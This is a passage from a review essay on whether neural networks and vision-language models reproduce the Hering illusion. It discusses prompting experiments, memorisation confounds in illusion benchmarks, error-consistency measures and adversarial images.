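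**Next-frame prediction.** In flat video, upright edges stay straight as the camera advances, like the two pillars in the earlier example. Even if the network shifted a bar along with nearby dots, it would shift every part of the bar equally, provided the dots were equally far away on average at each height. So the bars might spread apart during expansion and move closer together during contraction, but they should not bow. A network trained on wide-angle footage might bow them outward during expansion and inward during contraction.

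PredNet's memory could complicate this. It keeps traces of earlier frames, which might act like streaks inside the network. A decoder attached to the inner layers could then show the bars bowing outward for both directions of motion, even if they were straight in the predicted picture.

The table compares these predictions with those of the main explanations for the human illusion.

| Explanation or network | Expanding dots | Contracting dots | Motionless dots |
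|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate forecast of the next moment | Outward | Inward | No bow |
| Rule that treats all radial flow as forward motion | Outward | Outward | No bow |
| Angle expansion caused by streaks | Outward | Outward | No bow |
| Still-image network, single frames | No bow | No bow | No bow |
| Still-image network, averaged frames | Outward, or inward if lines blend | Same as for expanding dots | No bow |
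| Next-frame predictor, flat video | No bow, but bars may spread | No bow, but bars may move closer | No bow |

The forward-motion rule and angle expansion predict the same bows, so a network that matched people would not show which explanation was right, but changing its training might. A researcher could train one predictor on wide-angle video of people walking forward and another on the same video played backward. Both would learn from the same still frames, and so from the same lines and angles. If the rule comes from experience of forward motion, the first network should bow the bars outward and the second inward, whichever way the dots move. If streaks cause the bow, both should bow the bars outward.

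Including a display in which the direction of motion changes what people see would also help. In *A new motion illusion based on competition between two kinds of motion*, Gori, Giora and colleagues (2011) asked people to move their heads quickly toward a grating of straight stripes, from about 80 to 40 centimetres away. The stripes seemed to bulge outward and the pattern seemed to widen. When people moved back, the distortion reversed and the pattern seemed to shrink. Unlike the bars in the Hering display, these stripes expand and contract on the retina. A video network that reversed its distortion for the grating, but bowed the Hering bars outward for both directions of dot motion, would match people far more specifically than one that only bowed the bars.

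## Do models that answer in words report bowed lines?

Claude Sonnet 5.5, a vision-language model from Anthropic, almost always answers that the target lines of a Hering figure look bent, and it usually does so after a user has told it that the lines are straight. These results come from Watanabe, who tested 25 illusions and published separate scores for this one. However, a model could get the same scores just by recognising a drawing of lines over spokes, and tests of other illusions show that models often answer from memory of a famous figure.

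### Eight ways of asking

Watanabe wrote a program that drew each illusion in three forms. For the Hering illusion, these were the Hering figure, the Wundt figure and a control image without the spokes. The program made four drawings of each form, varying the colours, sizes, line widths and positions, which gave 300 pictures in all. Because the drawings were new, the models could not have seen them in training.

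Watanabe then asked about every picture at eight levels of instruction. With the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, the levels were:

1. State falsely that the line people see as shorter is slightly longer, then ask which line looks longer.
2. Ask which line looks longer, with no other information.
3. Warn the model not to be fooled by appearances.
4. Ask which line is actually longer.
5. Tell the model that the picture is an illusion.
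6. Tell it what kind of illusion it is.
7. Tell it the illusion's name.
8. State that the lines are equal, then ask which one looks longer even so.

Levels 3 and 5 to 7 also ended with a question about how the lines look, so only level 4 had a question about their actual shape.

Watanabe tested two Anthropic models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, with "thinking" switched off and on. Thinking lets a model write out its reasoning before it answers. Each level had three wordings, and Watanabe asked each wording 16 times per picture, always in a new conversation. Each answer had to be a single word. This gave 300 × 8 × 3 × 16 = 115,200 answers for each model in each thinking setting, or 460,800 in total.

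With thinking on, Haiku reasoned before answering 99% of the time, but Sonnet did so only 31% of the time. Sonnet's thinking-on and thinking-off settings therefore differ less than one would expect.

For illusions with a yes-or-no question, such as the Hering, Watanabe calculated a stimulus effect:

Δ = share of illusion answers with the distorting elements − share without them

If a model calls the lines bent in 90% of its answers about drawings with spokes and in 20% of its answers about plain lines, Δ is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. The subtraction removes the effect of any general tendency to answer "bent".

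### Scores for the Hering figure

The table gives the stimulus effect for the Hering and Zöllner illusions, first with the neutral question and then after Watanabe told the model the truth.

| Model | Hering, neutral | Hering, told the truth | Zöllner, neutral | Zöllner, told the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5, thinking on | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| Sonnet 5.5, thinking off | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
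| Haiku 5.5, thinking on | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Haiku 5.5, thinking off | 0.46 | 0.03 | −0.01 | −0.03 |

With the neutral question, the models almost never gave the illusion answer for the Hering control images. The average share across the four settings rounds to 0.00, which, with 192 answers per setting, means at most three illusion answers out of 768. The neutral scores in the table are therefore close to the actual share of illusion answers for the drawings with spokes.

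The scores after the model is told the truth are harder to interpret, because the words "even so" could lead it to say that the lines look bent, with or without spokes. Watanabe's table doesn't give the control share at this level, but the scores limit what it could be. Shares range from 0 to 1, so a Δ of 0.89 means that Sonnet with thinking gave the illusion answer for at least 89% of the drawings with spokes and at most 11% of the plain ones. Haiku's Δ of 0.03 without thinking is compatible with almost any control share, so Haiku may have accepted that the lines were straight or called them bent in both kinds of drawing.

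Haiku's neutral scores of almost 0.50 also have several possible explanations, because each score pools four Hering drawings with four Wundt drawings. A model would score 0.50 if it called the lines bent in every Hering drawing and straight in every Wundt drawing, but it would also average 0.50 by guessing on all eight. Watanabe released every answer, so anyone can check which explanation is right.

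Eight drawings with spokes is a small sample, even though each setting gave 384 answers about them at each level. Asking the same question 16 times shows how consistent a model is, but not how it would respond to other drawings. Watanabe calculated confidence intervals by counting each combination of picture and wording as a separate observation. If the answer depends mostly on the picture, those intervals are too narrow.

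In people, the Hering and Zöllner illusions both seem to involve the same small tilts, so a model with one illusion might be expected to have the other. Haiku with thinking scored 0.49 on the Hering figure but only 0.10 on the Zöllner with the neutral question. This is only weak evidence against a common cause in Haiku, because a slight tilt may be harder to report than a bend, and the models sometimes gave the illusion answer for the Zöllner control images too.

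### Recognising the spokes would be enough

Suppose a model answers "bent" whenever a drawing has lines over spokes and "straight" otherwise. It would call the lines bent in every Hering and Wundt drawing and straight in every control image, so it would score 1.00, the same as a model that represented the bow perfectly.

Watanabe's design couldn't distinguish between these two models. The expected answer was the same for the Hering and Wundt figures, so the study did not test whether the models represented the lines as bowing outward in one figure and inward in the other.

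The reversed drawings were more useful for illusions with a two-sided question. Reversing the fins of a Müller-Lyer figure changes which line people see as longer. Sonnet's answers switched with the fins every time it named a line, so they did not come from favouring the top or bottom line.

Watanabe's question about which way the Rotating Snakes rings turned revealed a difference between Sonnet and Haiku that asking only whether the rings moved would have largely missed. In 92% to 100% of their answers about a control version, the models said that it rotated, although its shades were in an order that people do not see as moving. With the neutral question, 99% of the directions that Sonnet with thinking gave matched the one people see, while Haiku chose the same direction whichever way the pattern ran.

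The Hering control images were also easier than some of the others. For example, the Fraser spiral is a set of circles that look like a spiral because they are drawn as twisted cords. Its control image removed the twist, but the models still called it a spiral almost every time. People don't see a triangle in a Kanizsa figure whose notches face outward, but the models reported one in at least 90% of their answers. In a check before the main experiment, summaries of the models' thinking included the illusion's name and typical answer before the models gave their own.

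Those control images still resembled the famous figures. Two parallel lines without spokes do not look much like a Hering figure, so nothing would lead a model that relied on recognizing the illusion to call them bent. A control image with scrambled spokes would have been a harder test.

Watanabe also found some evidence that the pictures affected the answers. In the two-sided questions, Sonnet usually repeated the false statement when shown a control image. With illusion drawings, the models' answers mostly contradicted the statement and agreed with the illusion. This shows that the models were not just repeating the prompt, but they may still have been recognising the figure. The result is also weak evidence about the Hering figure, because a false statement that the lines were bent would have agreed with the illusion.

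### Asking for the physical fact

When Watanabe asked for the physical fact, the share of illusion answers, averaged across the illusions, fell to 13% for Haiku without thinking, 3% for Haiku with thinking and less than 1% for Sonnet in both settings. The illusion answers returned when Watanabe asked about appearance again, even when the prompt included the illusion's name or the true answer.

People show a similar pattern, but the models may simply have learned how people describe these figures, as Watanabe acknowledged. A model that had learned from text that the lines look bent but are straight could answer "bent" when asked how they look and "straight" when asked what shape they are, without measuring anything in the picture.

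Watanabe tried to rule out a basic failure to detect size differences by including some pictures with a real difference, such as one line 10% longer than the other. Haiku with thinking turned off chose the larger item 77% of the time, and the other three model settings did so at least 99% of the time.

This check did not cover the Hering figure, because none of its drawings had target lines that were actually curved. A difference of 10% is also large compared with the human Hering illusion, for which Vaughn and Eagleman measured a bow of about 1% of the lines' length. Watanabe included real differences only in control images and never combined them with the distorting elements, which is where other models have done worst.

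### Changing the drawing without changing the answer

Sun and colleagues tested that combination. GPT-5 gave the correct answer for most of the original illusions but for almost none of the altered ones, in which the targets really differed.

The study included a horizontal and a vertical Hering figure. The models were asked whether the two lines were straight, and the correct answer changed from yes to no in the altered versions. The models tended to keep the textbook answer, "straight", even when the lines were not, whereas people see straight lines as bent.

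Sun and colleagues published separate scores for the Müller-Lyer and Ebbinghaus illusions, but not for the Hering. They placed it in a group of nine orientation figures, along with two versions of the Zöllner and five other drawings. For the altered drawings in this group, OpenAI's models were on average 31 percentage points less accurate with the distorting elements present than without them. The gap was 19 points for Google's models and 9 for Alibaba's Qwen models.

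These averages poorly predict accuracy on any one illusion. Qwen3-VL-235B, for example, answered correctly for 99% of the altered Müller-Lyer drawings and none of the altered Ebbinghaus drawings.

To separate memory from general difficulty, Sun and colleagues compared the drop in accuracy on the illusions with the drop on control images:

R = |A(original) − A(altered)| / |A(original control) − A(altered control)|

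Here A is the model's percentage accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 87.3 points on the illusions and 44.3 points on the control images, so R was 1.97. The paper interprets this as a sign that memory had overridden the picture. The accuracy of Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, fell by 40.4 points on the illusions and 39.8 on the controls, so R was 1.01. The paper describes this as competition between perception and memory.

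Opus 4.1's errors look more like general trouble with busy drawings than an effect of memory. If a model has memorized that the targets in famous illusions are the same, this should help with the originals and hurt with the altered versions. The distorting elements lowered Opus's accuracy by about 21 points on the originals and 22 points on the altered versions. They lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 5 and 48 points, as the memory explanation predicts.

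GPT-5's accuracy on the altered control images fell from about 70% to 25% as Sun and colleagues made the real differences larger. This is hard to explain either way, because larger differences should be easier to see and these images had no famous pattern to trigger a memory. Until someone explains the drop, the control scores are an uncertain measure of what GPT-5 can see.

Sun and colleagues also removed the targets from the figures and left only the distorting elements. For example, they showed models the fins of a Müller-Lyer figure without its lines and asked whether the two lines were equal. GPT-5 always gave the answer that is correct for the complete figure. It did the same for the Ebbinghaus figure without its central circles, but Claude Opus 4.1 never did.

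This is good evidence that GPT-5 was completing a familiar pattern, though the test accepted only yes or no, so a model couldn't answer that the lines were missing. The equivalent test for the Hering figure would show only the spokes and ask whether the two lines are straight.

### When "straight" is the answer of someone with the illusion

People may see the target lines in an altered Hering drawing as straight when the lines really bend slightly inward, as in nullification. A model with exactly the human illusion would then answer "straight", which would count as wrong on a test scored against the lines' true shape. The altered size illusions may have the same problem.

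Still answering "straight" is therefore evidence of recall only if people see the altered lines as bent. They would see a strong inward bend, and also any outward bend large enough to notice without the spokes, because the illusion would add to it. A score averaged over bends of different sizes and directions can't distinguish a model that has the illusion from one that recalls the textbook answer.

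### Illusions that are not illusions

A simpler test of memory uses pictures that resemble illusions but look exactly as they are. Tomer Ullman tried this in *The Illusion-Illusion* (2024) with pictures such as lines that really are crooked and circles that really differ in size. Many of the vision-language models available at the time mistook these pictures for illusions.

The Hering test needs lines that really bow outward over spokes, and crooked lines are close to that. If a model answers that the bowed lines only appear to bow, it has recognised the figure but failed to check the lines.

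Ullman asked open-ended questions, judged the answers himself and did not test people. In *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features of Illusions?* (2025), Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues used fixed answer options and checked a sample of their pictures with 52 people. They made 28 genuine illusions of 14 types, 28 fake illusions that looked similar, and a control image for each. They asked two questions about every picture, one about how it appeared and one about how it actually was.

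GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered both questions correctly for 21 of the 28 genuine illusions (75%, compared with 62.5% for people). But when Shinozaki and colleagues showed it the 21 matching fakes, it got both answers right for only three, while people were right about all the fakes. For 17 of the fakes, GPT-4o correctly described how the picture appeared but got the physical fact wrong. In one example, two circles differed in size, and a model answered that one looked bigger but that they were really the same size.

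Anthropic's Claude 3.5 did even worse. It answered both questions correctly for 17 genuine illusions, but for none of the matching fakes.

The control images, which lacked the distorting elements, suggest that the two models failed for different reasons. GPT-4o was right about 11 of the 21 controls that matched the fakes, so the familiar pattern had probably caused many of its errors. Claude 3.5 was right about only two of 17, missing most of the real differences, which suggests that it had trouble comparing simple shapes.

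The test with people also led Shinozaki and colleagues to remove a Ponzo illusion they had drawn, because only 28.9% of people saw its lines as unequal. Watanabe did not show the new drawings to people. Sonnet showed no consistent Ponzo illusion in Watanabe's study, so it is unclear whether the model lacked the illusion or the drawings produced only a weak one. The same uncertainty applies to the Hering drawings, although that illusion is usually strong with enough spokes.

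### What the larger benchmarks add

We can learn little about the Hering figure from larger sets of illusion questions, because their scores are averages over many kinds of picture. Their results do show how easily a model can reach the right answer without using the picture.

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Believing?*, collected 1,004 multiple-choice questions about illusions and other odd pictures, such as hands with six fingers. People averaged 93.3%, and the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 69.2%. The models did much better on the geometric questions, which included the Zöllner figure. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 97.2% on them, compared with 98.8% for people.

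GPT-4 Turbo scored 61.1% on the geometric questions without being shown the pictures, compared with 29.6% for random guessing. It scored 88% on illusions of motion, probably because printed pictures do not move. The question alone often reveals that the picture is an illusion, which makes the textbook answer a good guess.

This problem affects Watanabe's neutral Hering result less. Watanabe asked the same question about drawings with and without spokes and got the illusion answer only for those with spokes, so the answer must have depended on something in the picture, even if only the presence of the spokes.

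Asking models to reason step by step did not reliably help in the tests by Hou and colleagues. On the geometric questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.0% without a step-by-step prompt and between 82.2% and 83.5% with one. When a model misjudged the picture at the start, its reasoning tended to justify the mistake.

A contest at a 2026 computer vision conference had 630 test pictures, 120 of them labelled "Hering/Wundt". According to *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, contestants had to answer yes-or-no questions about original and altered illusions. The label covered straightness questions in general, including some about Zöllner lines and the edges of squares, and the paper gives no separate score for this label.

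The second-place entry used Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model. On a sample of 63 pictures, Opus scored 62.8% without help, where guessing would give 50%. The contestants raised this to 98.4% by editing the pictures, writing special prompts and taking a majority vote of five answers. On the full test, the same system scored 98.6% on the original illusions but 82.4% on the altered ones.

For some of the straightness questions, the edited pictures keep only the red target lines, with a blue grid drawn behind them. This removes the background that causes the illusion. A high score on these pictures shows that a model can judge a line against a grid, but not whether the original background affected its judgement.

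Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?*, used 650 photographs of real scenes instead of the classic figures, which they thought models had memorised. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 61.4%. The photographs came from web searches for real-world optical illusions, so some of them, with their captions, may also have been in the training data. Results on these photographs also can't show whether a model reports bowed lines in a Hering figure.

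### Drawings that a memory could not answer

A researcher could adapt the nullification test proposed earlier by generating new drawings with Watanabe's public program. Nobody has reported doing this.

The researcher could draw a single target line over a fan of spokes, with the spokes' meeting point on a randomly chosen side of the line. The model would then classify the line as straight, bent toward the meeting point or bent away from it. As in the earlier test, the line's real curvature would vary, and some drawings would have scrambled spokes or no spokes.

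A model that recognised only "a line over spokes" would have no null point. A model that had learned the general rule that the line appears to bend away from the meeting point could get the direction of the bow right, but it would still have trouble with the amount, because ordinary descriptions of the illusion do not explain how the bow depends on the drawing's layout.

According to the formula for a fan of spokes, moving a line like those in Vaughn and Eagleman's display from 1 degree to 4 degrees away from the point where the spokes meet should shrink the apparent bow by about a third. If the curvature needed to cancel a model's bow shrank in the same way, and the bow vanished when the spokes were scrambled, recall would be a poor explanation of its answers. People would need to be tested on the same drawings too, since nobody has measured whether the bow they see shrinks by that amount.

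## Does a shared error mean a shared mechanism, or only strange input?

VGG16's decoded errors on the Hering figure went in the same direction as people's. VGG16 learned only from photographs and category labels, so prior knowledge of the illusion from written descriptions can't explain the match. Three explanations remain: a shared mechanism, shared image statistics, or an accident of testing the network on a kind of picture it had never learned to process.

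### How foreign a line drawing is

People can recognise line drawings without practice. *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which infants recognised line drawings the first time they saw them, and adults classified line drawings as quickly as colour photographs. Most networks trained on photographs rely more on texture than on outline. If a picture combines a cat's outline with an elephant's skin, people call it a cat, but a typical network classifies it as an elephant. A Hering figure has no surface texture, so it lacks the features that such a network uses most.

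These networks can fail almost completely on drawings made only of lines. In *Abutting Grating Illusion*, Fan and Zeng (2022) filled 160 silhouettes and their backgrounds with thin parallel lines, shifting the lines inside each silhouette by half the distance between them. People see an edge where the two sets of lines meet, although no outline is drawn there. Most of the 109 trained networks they tested did little better than random guessing. Networks trained with DeepAugment, a method of altering the training photographs, did much better, so the difficulty depends partly on the training images.

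Strange input can cause an accidental bias that looks as consistent as a real illusion, because a trained network performs a fixed calculation. It gives the same answer every time it processes the same drawing, and usually a similar answer for a similar drawing.

Testing more networks helps less than one might hope. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and found that they shared mistakes with one another even more than people did with other people. If the outputs of ten such networks all showed the Hering lines bowing outward, the agreement might come from one accident common to all ten, and would not count as ten independent results.

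### How often directions match by chance

The main reply to the strange-input explanation is that unfamiliarity predicts errors but not their direction. If a network bent the target lines outward or inward with equal probability, independently for each figure, its chance of matching people on both the Hering and Wundt figures would be ½ × ½, or one in four. For eight figures with two possible directions each, the chance of matching people on all of them would be (½)⁸, or one in 256.

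Multiplying the chances for each figure is valid only if the figures are independent, but the Hering, Wundt, Orbison and Zöllner figures all depend on how a system handles lines that cross at acute angles. A network that widened such angles for some accidental reason would match people on all four, and one that narrowed them would match people on none. If widening and narrowing were equally likely, the chance of a perfect match would be one in two, however many such figures the researcher tested.

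VGG16 matched people on the Hering and Zöllner figures. By this simple calculation, the probability of a match by chance was therefore between one in four and one in two, which is too high to rule chance out.

Selective publication makes accidental matches more common in print. If four teams each tested a different network on two independent figures, with an even chance of a match on each figure, the chance that at least one network would match people on both is 1 − (¾)⁴, or 68%. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers commented on *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a post by the philosopher Deborah Mayo on the blog Error Statistics. He wrote that editors and reviewers much prefer reports of similarity between networks and people, and that two leading machine-learning conferences had rejected MindSet a total of three times. Bowers has an interest here because his colleagues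 built MindSet, but his complaint is a reason to wonder how many failed comparisons are never published.

A pattern of errors is better evidence than a single error because it is less likely to match by chance. In the tilt illusion, for instance, the error changes direction as the angle between the lines widens, and γ-Net reproduced the errors in both directions. Researchers can also compare the strength of illusions. If people rank five drawings from the strongest illusion to the weakest, a random ranking has a 1 in 120 chance of matching theirs, because there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 possible orders.

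Sun and Dekel's scintillating-grid results show a similar ordering. Changes that weaken the illusion in people, such as doubling the size of the discs, also weakened the effect in VGG-19. Rankings could still match because of a simple property of the pictures, such as the amount of ink in each drawing, so the researcher should check whether such properties produce the same order.

### Measuring whether two observers fail on the same images

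Geirhos and his co-authors proposed a measure called error consistency. It shows whether two observers get the same images right and wrong more often than their accuracy would lead us to expect. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on this share of the images:

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The researcher then compares this with the observed share, c_obs:

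κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose two observers judge 200 drawings and each is right on 70% of them. By chance, they would both be right on 98 drawings and both be wrong on 18, so they would agree on 116, or 58%. If they actually agree on 158, or 79%, κ is (0.79 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.5, and they are both wrong on 39 drawings, more than twice as many as chance predicts. A κ of 0 means no agreement beyond chance, and 1 means they always succeed and fail together.

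Geirhos and colleagues applied this to object recognition. For pictures that combined one object's outline with another's texture, the average κ was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard classifier. Agreement between people and networks was also close to zero for drawings made by tracing the edges in photographs, the pictures most like a Hering figure. Networks that were more accurate on photographs agreed with people no more closely. But two networks of different designs had a κ of 0.793 with each other.

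Part of the gap between people and networks comes from the measure. People recognised 75% of silhouettes on average, and the networks 54%. Two observers with those scores can agree on at most 79% of the images, while chance predicts 52%, so κ cannot exceed 0.56 however much their errors overlap. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) concluded that differences in accuracy explain at least part of the low agreement. It also attributed the high agreement between networks to biases in their decoders. In its comparison with monkeys, the average κ was 0.13 between a network and a monkey's brain, 0.22 between two monkeys and 0.23 between two networks.

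Agreement with people has risen in newer models. On *LAION-C* (2025), a set of images designed to be unfamiliar even to models trained on huge web collections, κ ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes, and 34 of them were more accurate than people. Four of those 34, led by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, also agreed with people as much as people agreed with each other. The other 30 reached a median of 78% of that level.

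Small differences between models mean little. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) added confidence intervals to earlier results and found that every model's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. People still agreed more with one another than with the models. A model's agreement with people on one task is also a poor guide to its agreement on another. Athreya and Malladi found that the models' rankings changed considerably between silhouettes and tasks such as picking the odd colour out of three. A model that misjudges the same silhouettes as people may therefore not judge the straight lines in the Hering illusion to be curved.

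### Adapting error consistency to bent lines

Researchers have used κ mainly for recognition, and applying it to the Hering illusion would require some changes. If a person and a network both misjudged every drawing, c_exp would be 1, and the formula would divide zero by zero. The drawings therefore need lines that are actually curved, by different amounts, so that the person and the network each judge some of them correctly. κ also ignores the direction of an error, so it could still be high if the network judged the lines to bow inward while the person saw them bow outward.

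A person and a network could also have a κ above zero without sharing an illusion, simply because some drawings are harder than others. Any imprecise observer will miss small bows more often than large ones. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* similarly suggests that people and networks may have behaved alike in its experiments because of the stimulus rather than any mechanism in the network.

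Comparing inward and outward bows of the same size would distinguish errors caused by the illusion from errors caused by imprecision. Suppose the spokes add an apparent outward bow of 1% of the line's length. A line that bows inward by 1% will then look straight, and one that bows outward by 1% will look twice as bent as it is. A person asked whether the lines are straight will usually be wrong about the inward bow and right about the outward one. An imprecise observer without the illusion will be wrong about both equally often.

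### Agreement without a common mechanism

Even a κ of 1 would not show how an observer reached its answers. Geirhos and his co-authors give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two programs that sort a list by different steps but always return the same result. Bowers and his co-authors cite Guest and Martin's example of a digital clock, which can perfectly predict the time on a mechanical one.

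Bowers and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a network on photographs that each contained a small patch of pixels revealing the category, so the network could ignore the objects. The researchers then compared the network's activity with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. With the patches in certain positions, the network's activity matched the recordings as well as the activity of a network trained on ordinary photographs did.

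For this reason, Bowers and his colleagues want severe tests, which a false claim would probably fail. Under the minimum requirement in Mayo's post, results that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method could hardly have exposed the claim's flaws. Bowers and his colleagues describe one test that used figures made of a few connected lines. When one line was moved from above its neighbour to below it, people treated the figure as a different object, but networks treated it as the same one. A test that compared only overall accuracy could have missed this difference.

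The published test of VGG16 was not severe in this sense. It lacked controls such as the Wundt figure and an untrained network, so a faulty decoder could have passed it.

Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues (2021), in *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, object instead that we may not know which illusions a good model of human vision should have. Some may reflect an essential part of seeing, while others may be quirks that a model can leave out. People also differ widely in how strongly illusions affect them, and a person's result on one illusion poorly predicts their result on another, even a similar one. A network with the Hering illusion but not the Zöllner illusion may therefore be no more unusual than some people.

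One recommendation is to treat networks as a different species and learn from how they differ from people. For example, networks can recognise objects without first separating them from the background, so recognition does not require that step. Similarly, an accurate classifier that represented the Hering lines as straight would show that a system can recognise objects well without being subject to the illusion.

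This objection is convincing when researchers rank models by how many illusions they share with people. It is less of a problem when they ask only why the lines in one figure look bent. They can study that in a network whether or not every good model of vision should have the illusion, as long as they compare the network with the range of human results and not just the average.

Other researchers regard shared illusions as signs of efficient vision. Yang and colleagues argue that brains and networks both must extract useful information from limited input, so they may adopt the same shortcuts and make the same mistakes. They point out that such mistakes can be helpful. For example, people see exaggerated contrast at the boundary between two shades of grey, which helps radiologists notice faint boundaries between tissues.

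The idea that the Hering illusion results from efficiency is hard to test until someone specifies the limits. A ruler shows that the lines are straight, so the drawing contains enough information for a correct answer, and any need for a shortcut must come from the observer. Similarly, *Distinguishing mirror from glass* describes pictures of shiny objects that people systematically misjudge but networks classify correctly, and concludes that people are not optimal at the task. Anyone proposing the efficiency explanation should therefore say which resource is scarce and show that the apparent bowing shrinks when a network has more of it.

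### A shared goal, shared statistics or a shared circuit

"The same mechanism" can mean several things. In the 1970s, David Marr and Tomaso Poggio distinguished three levels for describing a visual system: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A network and a person could match at one level without matching at the others.

People and vision networks might share the bias because it helps with a task both must do, such as finding the outlines of objects. If so, training the same network on the same photographs for a different task should change the illusory bowing of the lines.

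People and vision networks might share the error because both have adapted to scenes in which narrow crossing angles are more common than wide ones. If so, changing the mix of angles in a network's training images should change the illusory bow in the lines, even if the task stays the same.

Straight lines might appear bowed to both people and networks because, in both, units tuned to different angles suppress one another. If so, removing that suppression from a network should remove the bow but leave the network able to estimate the angle of a line shown alone.

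VGG16 can't literally share the cortex's circuit, because its units have no connections to other units in the same layer. However, a unit in a later layer can subtract one earlier unit's response from another's, so VGG16 might perform the same calculation with different wiring. γ-Net does have connections within a layer, but its designers built the suppression in.

There is good evidence that learning image statistics can produce a detailed resemblance to human perception. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* tested 25 image and video generators on pairs of pictures, one altered to look wrong. In one set, the alteration turned the eyes and mouth of a face upside down. People find this grotesque in an upright face but hardly notice it when the whole face is upside down. The alteration also raised the generators' prediction errors much more in upright faces. Across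 pairs of faces, the best generator's errors correlated at 0.84 with people's ratings. For pairs with altered shadows, reflections or lighting, the highest correlation was 0.64.

The generators had learned the distribution of images, not people's ratings, so the match supports the shared-statistics reading in general. The match was incomplete, since people noticed small errors in the colour of reflections that did not raise the generators' prediction errors. The experiment also measured how natural a picture looked rather than whether a line looked bent.

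Networks trained on images with the same statistics can still respond differently if their designs differ. *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* cites work on colour illusions that casts doubt on explanations based only on a system's goal. A researcher who changed the mix of angles in the training images should therefore repeat the experiment with several designs. If only one design responded as predicted, the statistics would be only part of the explanation.

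### What a still-image network can show about delay

The perceiving-the-present hypothesis attributes the bowing that people see to a correction for neural delay. A still-image network has no such delay to correct. It processes one picture at a time and is never trained to predict a later one. Bowers and his colleagues note that these networks represent time only as a series of processing steps. This is also true of γ-Net, which repeats its calculations on the same picture.

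A single still-image network that really has the Hering bias would show that a visual system can acquire the bias without correcting for delay. The VGG16 result doesn't yet show this, because there are doubts about its decoder.

Even if a network showed the Hering illusion, delay in visual processing could still contribute to the illusion in people, because two systems can reach the same error in different ways. The bias might also have begun as a by-product of measuring angles and then persisted because it happened to help people walking forward. Testing a network can't show whether people benefit from the bias.

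Results from networks can, however, change how strongly the illusion supports the hypothesis that vision corrects for delay. Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks there is a 90% chance that people would see the lines bow if vision corrects for delay, and a 30% chance if it doesn't. The illusion then favours delay correction by three to one. If experiments with networks showed that learning from still photographs usually produces the bow anyway, the second figure might also rise to 90%, and the illusion would no longer favour either view. Other evidence for delay correction, such as the flash-lag effect, would be unaffected.

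A network could learn from photographs that lines converge in the distance, because people often point cameras along roads and corridors. Such pictures might be said to contain traces of forward motion, but they would teach the network how scenes look, not how they will look a tenth of a second later. An error it shared with people would then be a case of shared statistics.

If a still-image network did not reproduce the Hering illusion, this would not show that the illusion requires delay correction, because the network might lack something else, such as suppression between units tuned to different angles.

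### Altered pictures that mislead both networks and people

Adversarial images are designed to make a network give a wrong answer. Often the designer starts with an ordinary photograph and calculates tiny pixel changes that make the network label an elephant, for example, as a clock. People usually still see the elephant, with a little noise, so these images have become a standard example of how differently networks and people see.

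Although people and networks differ, image alterations meant to mislead networks can also mislead people. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) first showed 38 people altered photographs very briefly. People chose the wrong category 4 to 9 percentage points more often when the alteration was meant to mislead networks than when the same alteration was upside down. Turning the alteration upside down kept its overall strength but removed most of its effect on the networks.

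The alterations may still have simply hidden important parts of the pictures. In a later experiment, 396 people compared two versions of a photograph for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like something the photograph didn't show, for example a cat. One version had an alteration that pushed networks toward "cat", and the other had the same alteration in mirror image. People chose the first version about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, and larger alterations had a larger effect.

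Veerabadran and colleagues think the cause is more likely to be image statistics that affect both people and networks than the networks' detailed design. Their experiment helps in judging the Hering result because they calculated the image alterations from the networks and then correctly predicted the direction of people's errors. This should not have worked if networks' errors on unusual pictures never had a counterpart in human vision.

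However, an alteration that completely changes a network's answer shifts people's choices by only a few points. Networks and people may use some of the same features but weight them very differently. The same could be true of the spokes in a Hering figure, so networks and people could err in the same direction but by different amounts.

Earlier work with stranger pictures shows how much the choice of answers can matter. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone asked people to guess how a network had labelled pictures, many of which looked like abstract patterns. In an experiment with 48 possible labels, close to 90% of people did better than chance by their method. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and found that people chose the network's label for only about 10% of the pictures, compared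 with 2% expected from guessing. By the original method, 45% of people guessing without seeing the pictures would have counted as agreeing with the network.

They then ran a new experiment with ten of the pictures and four possible labels for each. When the wrong labels were random, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels were things with similar colours or shapes, agreement fell to 28.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. A bright orange curve might suggest a volcano if the alternatives are random, but a table lamp or a lighter would fit it just as well.

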